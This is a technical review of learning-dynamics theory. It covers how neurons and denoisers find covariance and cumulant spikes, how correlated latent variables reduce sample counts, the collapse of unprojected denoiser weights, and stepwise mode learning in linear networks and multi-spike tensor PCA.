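The theorems for the classification task concern a single neuron σ(w·x) with w at length one. The label y is +1 for structured inputs and −1 for noise, and the loss is 1 − yσ(w·x), so training raises the neuron's output on structured inputs. Let a = w·u be the overlap with the covariance spike and b = w·v the overlap with the cumulant spike. Assume that u and v are perpendicular. While both overlaps are small, the average loss is, up to a constant,

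−(c₂₀a² + c₁₁ab + c₀₄b⁴).

If s₂ and s₄ are the second and fourth Hermite coefficients of σ, the three constants are

c₂₀ = s₂β_u/4
c₁₁ = s₂ r√(β_u q)/2
c₀₄ = −s₄q²/24.

Since the fourth cumulant along v is negative, the neuron moves towards v only if s₄ is negative too, and it moves towards u only if s₂ is positive. The ReLU has the right signs (s₂ ≈ 0.40 and s₄ ≈ −0.40), although the proofs require a smoothed version of it.

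We now let w follow the average gradient on the sphere and measure the training time τ in units of d/δ steps. To leading order, the overlaps obey

da/dτ = 2c₂₀a + c₁₁b
db/dτ = c₁₁a + 4c₀₄b³ − 2c₂₀a²b.

(In the paper, the second equation starts with c₁₁b, but the loss gives c₁₁a, which the proof also uses.) The last term appears because w has fixed length, so as w turns towards u, less of its length remains for v.

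With independent latent variables, c₁₁ is zero. The overlap a grows exponentially and reaches a fixed size after about log d/(4c₂₀). Even without the last term, the overlap b grows only at a rate proportional to b³, so it takes about d/(8c₀₄) to reach a fixed size. For d = 1,000, these times are 1.7/c₂₀ and 125/c₀₄. The last term pulls b back towards zero once c₂₀a² exceeds 2c₀₄b², so a single neuron that has turned towards u may never align with v.

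When the latent variables are independent, finding u doesn't help find v, because the average of hᵢ(u·x)hⱼ(v·x) is the average of hᵢ(u·x) times the average of hⱼ(v·x). The second average is zero for j = 1, 2 and 3, so every term of the loss that contains b contains it to the fourth power or higher, whatever the power of a.

A positive correlation adds the term c₁₁ab. Near the start the cubic terms are negligible, and the two equations become linear. Their growing solution has the rate

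g = c₂₀ + √(c₂₀² + c₁₁²),

and along it the ratio b/a is c₁₁/g. The overlap with v thus grows at the same pace as the overlap with u and stays a fixed fraction of it.

With the values from the 2024 simulations (β_u = 5, β_v = 10, d = 128, a ReLU, and ν equal to the sign of λ), the ratio b/a is about 0.31. If both overlaps start at 1/√128, or about 0.09, the push c₁₁a on b is about 800 times as strong as 4c₀₄b³. The information exponent of the whole loss is 2 with or without the correlation, but the correlation reduces the lowest order at which v appears from 4 to 2.

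### Sample counts and step sizes

These equations describe the average gradient. Bardone and Goldt also bounded the noise from individual samples, using the methods of Ben Arous and colleagues. Their Proposition 3 covers independent latent variables and any step size δ that tends to zero as d grows. In this setting, the overlap with v stays close to zero throughout training as long as the number of samples n is much smaller than both d³ and d/δ².

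Proposition 4 shows that the neuron weakly recovers u with n = θd samples when θ is at least of order log² d and δ is between 1/θ and 1/√θ. If the latent variables also have a positive correlation that stays fixed as d grows, and a and b start with the same sign, the neuron weakly recovers v within the same number of samples. At the best step size, slightly more than d log² d samples are enough for both directions.

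The 2024 paper collects these results in a table, together with the cases of a single spike. With the small steps taken from a remark after Proposition 4, the table reads as follows:

| Spikes in the data | Step size δ | Samples for u | Samples for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only u | just below 1/log d | enough well above d log² d, too few well below d log d | no such spike |
| Only v | just below 1/(d log d) | no such spike | enough well above d³ log² d, too few well below d³ |
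| Both, independent | just below 1/log d | enough well above d log² d | too few well below d log² d, no theorem beyond that |
| Both, independent | about 1/(d log d) | about d² log² d | too few well below d³ |
| Both, correlated | just below 1/log d | enough well above d log² d | enough well above d log² d |
| Both, correlated | about 1/(d log d) | about d² log² d | about d² log² d |

The printed table pairs δ ≈ 1/d² for the small steps with d² log d samples, but these entries are inconsistent. In the proof, the search takes about (d/δ) log d steps. With δ = 1/d², that would be d³ log d, and the advantage of correlated latent variables would disappear. The entries are consistent if 1/d² is the full step δ/d.

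The comparison between the rows depends on the step size. As in the search for a single direction, the gradient noise outgrows the starting overlap once n exceeds d/δ², and the proof of Proposition 3 then no longer controls b. For d = 1,000 and δ near 1/log d, this happens after about 48,000 samples, roughly where Proposition 4 starts to guarantee success. At this step size, no theorem rules out that a neuron with independent latent variables finds v between 48,000 and a billion samples. Bardone and Goldt expect only chance overlaps there, which the noise would soon erase. The lower bound of Barzilai and Shamir for larger steps doesn't apply here, because it assumes Gaussian inputs.

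The comparison is complete for small steps. With δ = 1/(d log d), v needs at least about d³ samples if the latent variables are independent and about d² log² d if they are correlated. For d = 1,000, these are 1 billion and 48 million samples. The proven advantage of correlation at equal step size is therefore a factor of about d/log² d, or about 20 in this example. The much larger gap between d³ and d log² d is between results for two different step sizes.

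Proposition 3 is also only a negative result. No result guarantees that a single neuron finds v after d³ samples when u is present and the latent variables are independent, and the pull towards zero in the second equation is a reason to doubt that it does.

### The condition on the signs

Half of all random starts satisfy the condition that a and b have the same sign. If the signs differ, the correlation at first pushes both overlaps towards zero. Bardone and Goldt suggest that the condition could be fundamental for a single neuron.

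The linear equations suggest that this condition matters less. Suppose a starts at 0.01 and b at −0.01. One of the two overlaps soon crosses zero, and then both grow together with the same sign. The time this crossing takes doesn't depend on d, while the whole search takes time of order log d. Only a start very close to the one shrinking solution would take much longer. Similarly, PCA run as power iteration works from almost any random start. This doesn't prove the same for SGD with noise, but it suggests that only the method of proof requires the condition. The condition wasn't a problem for the wide networks in the simulations, since many of their neurons start with matching signs. If the correlation is negative, replacing v by −v makes it positive, so the same results hold for starts with opposite signs.

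The proof must also account for the rescaling of w, which removes about δ²b/d from b each time. For a, the drift 2c₂₀a·δ/d easily exceeds the corresponding loss when δ is small. But b has no drift proportional to itself, so Bardone and Goldt compare it with a. While b is smaller than a, the push from a exceeds the loss. When b is larger, it is already above the exponential curve they need as a lower bound.

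They also had to rule out one overlap reaching its threshold while the other is still near zero. The leading overlap takes at least about d/δ steps to climb from half its threshold to the threshold, and during that time it pushes the other overlap to a fixed size as well.

### The same result for a denoiser

Proposition 4.6 of Bardone and colleagues carries both results over to the denoiser −x − σ(w·x)w. The effective nonlinearity F now takes the place of the neuron's activation. Let F₁ and F₃ be its first and third Hermite coefficients, called b₁ and b₃ earlier. If we leave out the pull from the fixed length of w, the early equations are

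da/dτ = F₁e⁻²ᵗ(β_u a + r√(β_uβ_v) b)
db/dτ = F₁e⁻²ᵗ r√(β_uβ_v) a − (F₃/3)e⁻⁴ᵗβ_v² b³,

where t is still the noise level. The proposition requires F₁ > 0 and F₃ < 0, so that both the covariance and the fourth cumulant attract w. The activation σ must also have bounded first, second and third derivatives. One suitable choice is σ(y) = −tanh(y), for which F₁ is about 1.0 and F₃ about −1.1.

Under these conditions, the sample counts are the same as for classification. The proof shows that the average gradient has the same expansion as in the 2024 paper and then reuses that paper's argument, so the limits are also the same. The text around the proposition states that independent latent variables require at least d³ samples, but the proposition applies only when n is well below d/δ², so it establishes the full d³ only for small steps.

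In the denoising equations, noise weakens the term that links a and b by a factor of only e⁻²ᵗ, the same as the covariance, while it weakens the fourth cumulant by e⁻⁴ᵗ. So when the latent variables are correlated, a denoiser can start to find v even in heavily noised samples where the fourth cumulant has almost vanished.

### Simulations with both spikes

Bardone and Goldt trained two-layer networks with 512 ReLU neurons on the classification task in 128 dimensions, with one fresh sample per step. The second layer's learning rate was a hundredth of the first's. With independent latent variables, the networks began to use the cumulant spike only after a million steps or more. When ν was the sign of λ, they did so after about 10,000 steps. The plateaus disappeared, and the test error decayed smoothly, as it did on CIFAR-10.

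Whenever a network learned a direction that was missing from one of the simplified test sets, its error on that set rose. The error rose because the network had begun to rely on that direction, not because it was overfitting.

For d = 128, d³ is about 2.1 million and d log² d is about 3,000, so the observed times are of the predicted size, though results at a single dimension cannot test the powers of d. The theorems also don't cover these networks, which have many neurons and a covariance spike too strong for the proof. The Hermite expansion requires the likelihood ratio of structured inputs to noise to have a finite average square under the noise distribution. For a Gaussian spike this means β_u < 1, but the simulations used β_u = 5.

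For denoising, Bardone and colleagues trained wide two-layer ReLU autoencoders with SGD and tracked the overlap of their first-layer weights with v. They plotted this overlap against the number of steps, divided by d³ for runs with only a cumulant spike and by d for runs with both spikes and correlated latent variables. At d = 100, one unit on the axis is a million steps in the first case and a hundred in the second. The theory predicts that curves for different dimensions will look similar in these units, apart from logarithms.

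The two sets of runs differ in correlation, and the first has no covariance spike. Their results also depend on network width. A single ReLU unit has F₁ = −1.5, which violates the condition of Proposition 4.6 and would push w away from u. The autoencoders therefore support the predicted scales but do not test the proposition itself.

Another experiment used a three-layer denoiser on data with both spikes in 100 dimensions. The network also had a linear map from input to output, so it could represent the Gaussian part of the score directly. Bardone and colleagues compared the network's loss on the real data with its loss on Gaussian clone datasets, and found that the network used the covariance before the higher-order statistics. But they set β_u to 100, which gives the data a variance of 101 along u. With such a strong spike, we can't tell whether the network learned the covariance first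 because it is a lower-order statistic or because its signal was so strong. They also used the optimiser Adam, which the theory doesn't cover.

### How much of the work does the covariance do?

An obvious objection is that correlated latent variables make the task easier by putting the answer into the covariance. With perpendicular spikes, the covariance of the structured inputs is

I + β_u uuᵀ + r√(β_u q)(uvᵀ + vuᵀ).

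The last term contains v, so v is no longer hidden from second-order statistics. For the values in the 2024 simulations, the leading eigenvector of this matrix has an overlap of 0.96 with u and 0.29 with v. PCA alone would therefore weakly recover v.

The objection is correct about the theorem. The term c₁₁ab is second-order, and Proposition 4 guarantees only that the overlap stays above some fixed value, which the covariance is enough to explain.

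Bardone and Goldt also tested whether the network goes on to use the non-Gaussian part of the data. They replaced the structured inputs in the test set with Gaussian inputs that had the same mean and covariance, including the term with v. A network that used only the covariance would do equally well on both test sets. With independent latent variables, the errors on the two sets agreed until the network learned the cumulant spike, at about ten million steps by the estimate in their text. With correlated latent variables, the errors separated after about 10,000 steps, which means the network began using information that the covariance doesn't contain about a hundred to a thousand times earlier.

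Their explanation is that the covariance gives some neurons a head start. The push from the fourth cumulant grows as the cube of the overlap b. In 128 dimensions, raising b from 0.09 to 0.29 makes the push about 35 times as strong. In 10,000 dimensions, b starts near 0.01, so reaching 0.29 makes it about 25,000 times as strong. After the head start, the push no longer depends on the dimension d, so the long wait for the fourth-order signal disappears. The theorems don't cover this second stage, because the expansion of the loss is no longer valid once the overlaps are large.

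The autoencoder of Conde Mendes and colleagues is a more direct answer to the objection. With a suitable activation, it finds both directions in a time of order log d even though r = 0 and the covariance contains no information about v. The dependence between its latent variables puts a term a²b or a³b into the loss instead of ab. The essential requirement is therefore a dependence, with correlation as the simplest case, that gives the loss a term linear in b and multiplied by some power of a.

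Conde Mendes and colleagues also calculated how many samples approximate message passing (AMP) needs on such data. AMP is an iterative algorithm that many researchers believe to be as good as any efficient method for problems of this kind. If the latent variables are dependent but uncorrelated, AMP starts to find both directions once n exceeds d/β_u², which is also the threshold at which PCA first detects u. If the latent variables are correlated, the threshold is lower for both directions, so the correlation also helps AMP find u.

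### Why overlapping directions are not enough

One could also link the two spikes geometrically, by giving u and v a fixed overlap ρ and keeping the latent variables independent. Bardone and Goldt state that this does not speed up learning, but they give no separate proof.

Because the cumulants of independent variables add, the projection w·x has an excess variance of β_u a² and a fourth cumulant of −2q²b⁴, whatever the angle between u and v. The covariance still depends only on u, not v, and the loss has no ab term. A neuron that has found u has an overlap of ρ with v only because v partly points along u, and it has learned nothing about the component of v orthogonal to u.

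The fourth cumulant does push the neuron towards that remaining part, with a strength proportional to ρ³, while the fixed length of w pulls it back. If we set ρ = 0.3, use the strengths from the simulations, and extend the early equations to a neuron that has fully turned towards u, the two forces balance at an overlap of only about 0.001 with the new part of v. A random start in 128 dimensions already has an overlap of about 0.09. Since the push doesn't vanish as d grows, it could still matter in extremely high dimensions, so the claim is safer for realistic values of d than as a limit theorem.

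### A product term in the target

The same effect exists when the inputs are plain Gaussian noise and the structure lies in the labels. Bardone and Goldt trained their two-layer networks on the target

h₁(m·x) + h₂(u·x) + h₄(v·x),

in which the three directions have information exponents 1, 2 and 4. The networks found m first, then u, and v only much later. For standard Gaussian inputs, the projections onto perpendicular directions are always independent, so there are no latent variables to correlate. But we can add the product

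h₁(u·x)h₁(v·x)

to the target. Its correlation with a neuron σ(w·x) is s₂ab, which is the same mixed term as before. In terms of leaps, the product makes v linear once the network knows u, and the leap of the target falls from 4 to 2.

In the simulations, the networks learned v much earlier when the target included the product term, as measured by the average of the five largest overlaps between hidden neurons and v. Keeping the original target and correlating the inputs along u and v also helped. Both approaches require fitting the target and the inputs to each other, whereas the dependence in the mixed cumulant model is a property of the data alone.

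### When two signals share one loss

In the mixed cumulant model, the network learns the covariance signal first without any intervention, and the fourth-order signal doesn't interfere with it. This is not true of every problem with an easy and a hard signal. *Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model* (Tabanelli, Mergny and colleagues, 2025) studies two noisy datasets about the same samples. One is a matrix in which sample i contains the pattern v with strength uᵢ. The other is a three-way tensor in which sample i contains the product pattern xyᵀ with the same strength uᵢ, so the two datasets share the latent variable u.

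Recovering the tensor's pattern efficiently from the tensor alone requires noise lower by a factor of about √N than the level at which recovery is possible in principle, where N is the size of the data. An estimate of u from the matrix makes recovery easy. If we weight the samples by their estimated uᵢ and add them up, the tensor becomes an ordinary matrix that contains xyᵀ, and PCA can find the pattern there. Tabanelli and colleagues proved that a version of AMP tuned to the true distribution of the signals uses this link and learns the two parts in steps.

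By contrast, minimising one combined loss for the matrix and the tensor makes even the matrix harder to recover, according to an analysis of a variant of AMP that stands in for gradient-based training. The method fails at a lower noise level than it does with the matrix alone, even though the tensor adds information. Fitting the matrix first and using the result as the starting point for the tensor restores the best thresholds for weak recovery, and two rounds of PCA in that order are enough.

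## Why the weight vector is kept at fixed length

The sample counts for the denoiser assume projected SGD, which rescales the weight vector w to length one after every step. In supervised learning, this rescaling often serves only to simplify proofs. For instance, *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) derives the same leading-order equations with and without it in one regime of very wide networks. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) also omits the rescaling. In one of its experiments, on the target h₃ in 4,000 dimensions, a version of SGD that reuses samples still found the hidden direction from 80,000 samples.

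In the denoiser with one trainable direction, by contrast, Bardone and colleagues found that the weights can shrink towards zero without rescaling before w aligns with the cumulant spike.

### The radial term

Let r be the length of w, which can now change, and let y = w·x. The overlap m still refers to the direction of w alone, so w·v = rm. Differentiating the denoising loss and applying Stein's lemma, as before, gives

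−∇L = E[F̃(y) x + R(y) w],

F̃(y) = r²σ″(y) − r²σ(y)σ′(y) − σ(y) − yσ′(y),

R(y) = 2σ′(y) − σ(y)².

At r = 1, F̃ is the effective nonlinearity F from the projected case. The term with R is absent from that case because it points along w, so projected SGD removes it.

Suppose the data contain only a ±1 spike v, whose first non-zero Hermite coefficient is a₄. While the overlap is small, the gradient splits into a signal and a radial term:

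−∇L ≈ (a₄/3!) E[F̃‴(y)] (rm)³ v + Λ(r) w,

Λ(r) = E[F̃′(y)] + E[R(y)].

Here y is Gaussian with variance r². The signal has the cube of the overlap as a factor, and this cube is about 0.000001 at a random start in 10,000 dimensions. The radial term has no such small factor. If the contraction coefficient Λ is negative, each step shortens w a little, as weight decay does in ordinary training.

Proposition 4.7 of Bardone and colleagues describes the result. It makes these assumptions:

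- The activation σ is smooth.
- Either the data have zero mean along v or F̃ averages to zero, which is true for every odd σ.
- Λ(r) ≤ −k₀ for some fixed k₀ > 0 and every length r up to a limit above the starting length.
- The starting overlap and the step size η both tend to zero as d grows.

Then, with probability tending to one, w·v and the length of w stay below bounds that decay geometrically, up to errors that vanish as d grows. The network ends up at w = 0, where the denoiser is −x and does not depend on the spike.

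The proof treats training as a shrinking process with added noise. Each step multiplies w by about 1 + ηΛ. This shrinks w and also damps the noise from earlier steps. The printed proposition assumes only that η tends to zero, but the proof needs a stronger assumption. The gradient on a single sample can have length about √d, so η must be well below 1/d for the length of w to approach zero.

### The correct activation gets stuck too

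Bardone and colleagues found that this problem remains even when the denoiser has the right form. The matched activation σ* also has a negative Λ, and training from a random start leads to w = 0. They know of no earlier model in which a student network with exactly the right nonlinearity does worse than one with a different nonlinearity.

In the strong-noise limit, when the weight vector has length one, the radial term reduces w·v at a rate of (8/3)e⁻⁸ᵗm, while the signal term increases it at a rate of (8/3)e⁻⁸ᵗm³. The signal term is smaller by a factor of m², which is about 1/d at a random start. Projection removes the radial term, leaving the signal term to accumulate over about d³ steps.

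Bardone and colleagues give two reasons for the contraction. First, the squared error contributes the term −σ² to R. Many theoretical papers, including the earlier one by Bardone and Goldt, instead use a correlation loss, which does not penalize large outputs. Second, the denoising task contributes the term 2σ′, which comes from predicting the noise and has no counterpart in supervised learning.

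### A check on Gaussian data

We can test both reasons with a short calculation, which is this report's own. To a w with almost no overlap, data with a ±1 spike look like standard Gaussian data. For standard Gaussian data, −x is already the exact score, so the correction −σ(y)w is pure error. It raises the loss by half its average squared length:

L = C + ½r²E[σ(rg)²],

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. Differentiating with respect to r and dividing by −r gives

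Λ(r) = −(E[σ(rg)²] + r E[σ(rg)σ′(rg)g]).

The definition of Λ gives the same result, because E[F̃′] contains −2E[σ′] and E[R] contains +2E[σ′]. The denoising term therefore cancels, and only the squared-error part contracts w.

The −2E[σ′] term comes from the product yσ(y) in the loss, which an ordinary autoencoder also has. When σ has a negative average slope, this product alone would push w away from zero. Denoising still matters because predicting the noise cancels that push.

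If σ is odd and monotone, σ(rg)g and σ′(rg) never have opposite signs, so Λ is negative for every r > 0 unless σ is zero everywhere. The matched activation is odd but not monotone, since it slopes down near zero and up far from it. In the strong-noise limit its coefficient is

Λ(r) = −e⁻⁸ᵗr²(2 − 6r² + (20/3)r⁴),

which is negative for every r > 0. Numerical checks at weaker noise also gave negative values.

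But at r = 0 the formula gives Λ(0) = −σ(0)², which is zero for every odd activation. Proposition 4.7 requires Λ to stay below a fixed negative number down to r = 0, so for data with only a cumulant spike, the proposition doesn't apply to any odd activation, including the matched one. It does apply to a sigmoid, because σ(0) = ½ and Λ is at most −¼ at every length.

| Activation | Λ at length 1 | Λ near zero |
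|---|---|---|
| tanh(y) or −tanh(y) | −0.58 | −2r² |
| −tanh(10y)/10 | −0.0096 | −2r² |
| ReLU | −1 | −r² |
| ReLU² | −4.5 | −4.5r⁴ |
| sigmoid | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| matched, strong noise | −(8/3)e⁻⁸ᵗ | −2e⁻⁸ᵗr² |

The second row contradicts another statement in the paper, where Bardone and colleagues give −tanh(10y)/10 as an example of how a small rescaling can make Λ positive at every length. By the formula above, the rescaling makes the contraction at length one about 60 times weaker but doesn't reverse it. On Gaussian data, Λ can't be positive at every length, because the loss would then fall below C, its value at w = 0, and C is the lowest possible loss.

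### What remains of the result

The main conclusion survives: without projection, a denoiser with an odd monotone activation or the matched one shrinks from a random start and doesn't find the cumulant spike in any reasonable time. But it shrinks more slowly than the proposition states. If s is the slope of σ at zero, the length near zero follows

dr/dT = −2s²r³,

where one unit of T is 1/η steps. The length therefore falls roughly as 1/(2|s|√T), which is a power law and not a geometric decay. With σ = −tanh, w still has a length of about 0.05 at T = 100 and 0.005 at T = 10,000. Gradient noise works against even this slow decay, because random steps lengthen w. For a step of δ/d, a rough estimate puts the balance at a length of about √δ.

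Since w never quite reaches zero, its direction could in principle still turn towards v. For the matched activation and small r, the loss is approximately

L = C + (e⁻⁸ᵗ/Δ⁴) r⁴ (½ − ⅔m⁴), with Δ = 1 − e⁻²ᵗ.

So zero isn't a true local minimum. If the overlap exceeds about 0.93, making w longer lowers the loss. From a random start, however, the turning slows down as w shrinks. The equation for the overlap is

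dm/dT = (8/3)(e⁻⁸ᵗ/Δ⁴) r²m³(1 − m²).

If r is fixed, the search takes time proportional to d. If r² instead falls as 1/T, the total turning grows only as the logarithm of T, and the search takes time of about e^(0.75d), which is more than 10³² for d = 100. This estimate uses the average gradient and ignores noise, but it shows that a slow decay of the weights is enough to stop the search.

### A covariance spike prevents the collapse

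The result changes when the data also contain a covariance signal. Let the noisy data have an excess variance a₂ along a direction u. For small w, the leading term of the loss is then

L ≈ C + σ′(0) a₂ (w·u)².

Zero is unstable if σ′(0) is negative, because the loss then falls as w grows along u, but it stays attractive if σ′(0) is positive. In terms of Λ, the component of w along u gets the coefficient (1 + a₂)E[F̃′] + E[R], while the rest of w keeps the old coefficient. For σ = −tanh, the coefficient along u is about 1.03a₂ − 0.58 at length one, but it rises to 2a₂ as the length goes to zero. With a₂ = 0.3, for example, w·u shrinks at first and starts to grow once w is short enough, so training can still succeed when the coefficient is negative at the starting length.

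Klinger, Urfin and colleagues (2026) analysed this case for two Gaussian clusters in *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn*. Their denoiser is cx + w tanh(w·x), possibly with a bias inside the tanh, and training changes c and the length of w as well as its direction. They found that, near zero overlap, the part of w perpendicular to the cluster direction contracts steadily, with exactly the coefficient above. The overlap still grows, and training recovers the exact score.

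Here the shrinkage even helps w·u grow. When the excess variance is 1, the formulas of Klinger and colleagues give w·u an initial growth rate of about 0.45 per unit of T, which rises towards 2 as the perpendicular part shrinks. If we fix the length at one instead, the rate stays at about 1.03, so growth is faster at first but slower later. These rates describe training on the average gradient, with unlimited data.

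The power iteration of Shah and colleagues doesn't fix the length either, but it still finds the right direction because the covariance signal is linear in w. When the clusters are very close together, they put an upper limit on the length, which doesn't stop the weights from shrinking.

The projection is therefore essential for an isolated cumulant spike but much less important when the covariance also has structure, as it does in natural images. In the mixed cumulant model with σ = −tanh, for example, the covariance spike would pull w away from zero even without rescaling. But the theorem that correlated latent variables then lead w to the cumulant spike applies only to projected SGD.

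### Experiments with more neurons and layers

Practical networks have many neurons and don't rescale their weights, so Bardone and colleagues tested whether size removes the problem. They trained denoisers on data with only a ±1 spike in 100 dimensions, using five random initialisations for each network. They recorded the largest overlap between v and any first-layer neuron, dividing each overlap by the length of the neuron's weight vector.

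The two-layer networks were autoencoders that used the same weights for input and output, as the single-neuron denoiser does. They also had a trainable skip connection and an output bias. The deeper networks were residual networks with separate output weights.

| Network | Optimiser | Activation | Found the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| two layers, 1 neuron | Adam | same as for 100 neurons | no |
| two layers, 100 neurons | Adam | ReLU, ReLU² | yes |
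| two layers, 100 neurons | SGD | ReLU, ReLU² | yes |
| deeper residual network | Adam | ReLU² | no |
| deeper residual network | Adam | tanh, sigmoid | yes |

The learning rate was 0.0001 for Adam and 0.01 for SGD, and each step used 100 samples. The wide autoencoder succeeded with both optimisers, while the single neuron failed with Adam, and Bardone and colleagues attribute the difference to width. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection, because it changes the number of neurons and leaves the weights unconstrained in every run.

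They suggest that neurons in a wide network repel each other, which spreads them out and counteracts the pull towards zero. They present this as a conjecture. The squared error does penalise neurons that produce the same output, so some repulsion is plausible. But the Gaussian calculation suggests that repulsion alone isn't enough. With many neurons and the skip connection fixed at one, the loss on Gaussian data is

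L = C + ½E‖Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)wᵢ‖².

For ReLU neurons, doubling all the weights multiplies the second term by 16. Gradient descent with small steps must therefore reduce the total squared length of the weights, however the neurons are arranged. Something else has to stop the weights from collapsing, such as the trainable skip connection or the signal from the spike.

Width also gives the network a better start. In 100 dimensions, a typical neuron has an overlap of about 0.1 with the spike, but the best of 100 neurons has about 0.25. Because the fourth-order push depends on the cube of the overlap, it is about 15 times as strong on the best neuron as on a typical one. As the dimension grows, the typical overlap falls, and the best neuron's advantage over it doesn't grow. Experiments in higher dimensions with the same number of neurons could show how much of the success comes from this head start.

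Depth had mixed effects. Bardone and colleagues think that deep ReLU² networks fail because repeated squaring makes the activations explode. They suggest that in deep tanh and sigmoid networks, the early layers make Λ positive by rescaling the input for the later ones, as in the example of −tanh(10y)/10. On Gaussian data, such a rescaling can only weaken the contraction. The deep networks also have separate output weights, so the formula for Λ does not apply to them, and why they succeed is still an open question.

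## Strong features before weak ones

The experiments with a very strong covariance spike don't separate the effect of a signal's strength from the effect of its statistic's order. To isolate the effect of strength, we need models whose features all have the same order and the same leap.

### Two-layer linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved such a model in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). Their network has one hidden layer and no activation function, so its output is W₂W₁x. It can only represent linear functions, which a single matrix could also represent, but gradient descent updates the two matrices separately, which makes the training nonlinear.

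Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode links one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link.

In the simplest case, each mode has a hidden unit of its own, with a weight w₁ leading in and a weight w₂ leading out. The network has then learned the mode to the extent a = w₁w₂, and the mode adds ½(s − a)² to the loss. For small steps, gradient descent gives

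dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a),  dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a).

By the product rule, a grows at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so both squares are a and

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from a₀, the network has learned half of the mode at time

ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

For a₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of a mode of strength 4 at time 1.04 and half of a mode of strength 1 at time 3.45. When it has learned half of the strong mode, it has learned only 0.8 per cent of the weak one.

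The second layer causes this order. With a single layer of weights, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and every mode starting from zero would be half learned at t = ln 2 (about 0.69), whatever its strength. With two layers, a mode grows in proportion to how much of it the network has already learned, so a small difference in rate becomes a large difference in size. The order also depends on the algorithm. In the same network, spectral gradient descent takes equally large steps in all modes, which removes the strong modes' head start.

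### Small weights and the path between saddles

With the two modes above, the loss starts near ½(4² + 1²) = 8.5. It falls to about 0.5 once the network has learned the strong mode, and stays there until the weak mode has grown. This second plateau is a saddle, because the gradient is zero when a = 4 for the strong mode and a = 0 for the weak one, but increasing the weak mode's a would still lower the loss.

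The same is true of every point where the network has fully learned some modes and none of the others. Saxe and colleagues cite an earlier proof that linear networks have no bad local minima, only saddles and the best solution. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the best solution contains only the strongest modes.

How clearly the steps stand out depends on the initial weights:

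| Starting value a₀ | Strength 4 half learned at | Strength 1 half learned at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 2.42 |
| 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 | 5.01 |

A mode that starts small takes a time of about 2.2/s to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final size, however small a₀ is. For the weak mode this time is about 2.2, so the two rises overlap in the first row, while a long plateau separates them in the last.

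The weights also have to be roughly balanced. Training keeps the difference c = w₁² − w₂² constant, and the general equation is

da/dt = √(c² + 4a²) (s − a).

If c is much larger than 2s, the root is nearly constant, and a network starting from a = 0 learns half of every mode by time (ln 2)/c. So large initial weights in one layer are enough to stop the network from learning strong features before weak ones. Small initial weights in both layers prevent this because they make c small.

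The exact solution assumes that each mode starts with its own hidden direction. Saxe and colleagues tested it on linear networks with small random weights, where the modes compete for hidden units at first. The task had 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features that followed a tree of categories and subcategories. The solution approximated the simulated curves well, both for these networks and for a network with a tanh activation, but the researchers warned that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

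More layers make the plateaus longer. With L equal weights in a chain, each weight follows

dw/dt = (s − wᴸ)wᴸ⁻¹.

While w is small, this equation has the same form as the drift equation from the search for a single direction, with depth in place of the information exponent. A weight that starts at 0.01 takes a time of about 5/s to grow to order one with two layers, 100/s with three and 5,000/s with four. The waiting time is still inversely proportional to the strength s. But whoever initialises the network chooses the small starting weight, whereas the dimension of the data determines the starting overlap of 1/√d in the single-direction search.

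### Does noise change the order?

These equations follow the average gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds the noise of online SGD. The analysis assumes that the modes stay separate and the layers stay balanced, and it treats the noisy steps as a continuous-time process. Each mode then has its own equation, and the network still learns the modes in decreasing order of strength.

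With two layers, we can see why by computing the push from a single sample x. If v is the input direction of the mode and the labels contain no noise, the push on a is

2a(s − a)(v·x)².

The last factor averages 1 and is never negative, so to leading order, sampling changes how fast the mode grows but never reverses its growth. This noise is proportional to a(s − a), so it is small at the saddle, largest when the mode is half learned, and zero at the end. Corlouer and colleagues derived such a peak for networks of any depth and used it to predict when a four-layer network would learn each mode. Noise in the labels can push a mode up or down, so the modes keep fluctuating around their final values.

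In a simulation of a six-layer network with five modes, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent but took longer to learn each one. One likely reason is that growth near a saddle is multiplicative, and a product of uneven factors is typically smaller than a product of equal factors with the same average. Other experiments gave qualitatively similar results without the assumptions on the weights. The derivation leaves out the part of the noise that mixes the modes.

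### Several spikes in one tensor

Linear networks learn second-order statistics, the correlations between inputs and outputs. At higher orders, the starting overlaps matter as well as the strengths. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA*, extended the tensor problem from one hidden direction to r perpendicular ones. Each sample is an array with p indices that contains noise plus the signal

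√d (λ₁v₁⊗ᵖ + … + λᵣvᵣ⊗ᵖ),

where v⊗ᵖ is the array of all products of p coordinates of v. They train r weight vectors by online SGD and, after every step, make them perpendicular again and of length one. This is projected SGD for several vectors.

Let mᵢⱼ be the overlap of the j-th weight vector with the i-th spike. Near the start, and leaving out constants, the average gradient gives

dmᵢⱼ/dt = λᵢλⱼ mᵢⱼᵖ⁻¹.

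The factor λⱼ appears because the loss gives each weight vector a fixed weight of its own. For p ≥ 3, a positive overlap becomes large after a time proportional to

1/(λᵢλⱼ mᵢⱼ(0)ᵖ⁻²).

So the pair with the largest product λᵢλⱼmᵢⱼ(0)ᵖ⁻² aligns first. Once that weight vector points along its spike, it has almost no overlap with the other spikes, and the other weight vectors, which are perpendicular to it, have almost no overlap with its spike. The process then repeats among the remaining pairs. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo call this sequential elimination. They proved that it recovers all the spikes, whatever their strengths, from slightly more than dᵖ⁻² log d samples. The single-spike tensor example needed about dᵖ⁻¹. The difference comes from the factor √d in the signal, because the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal strength.

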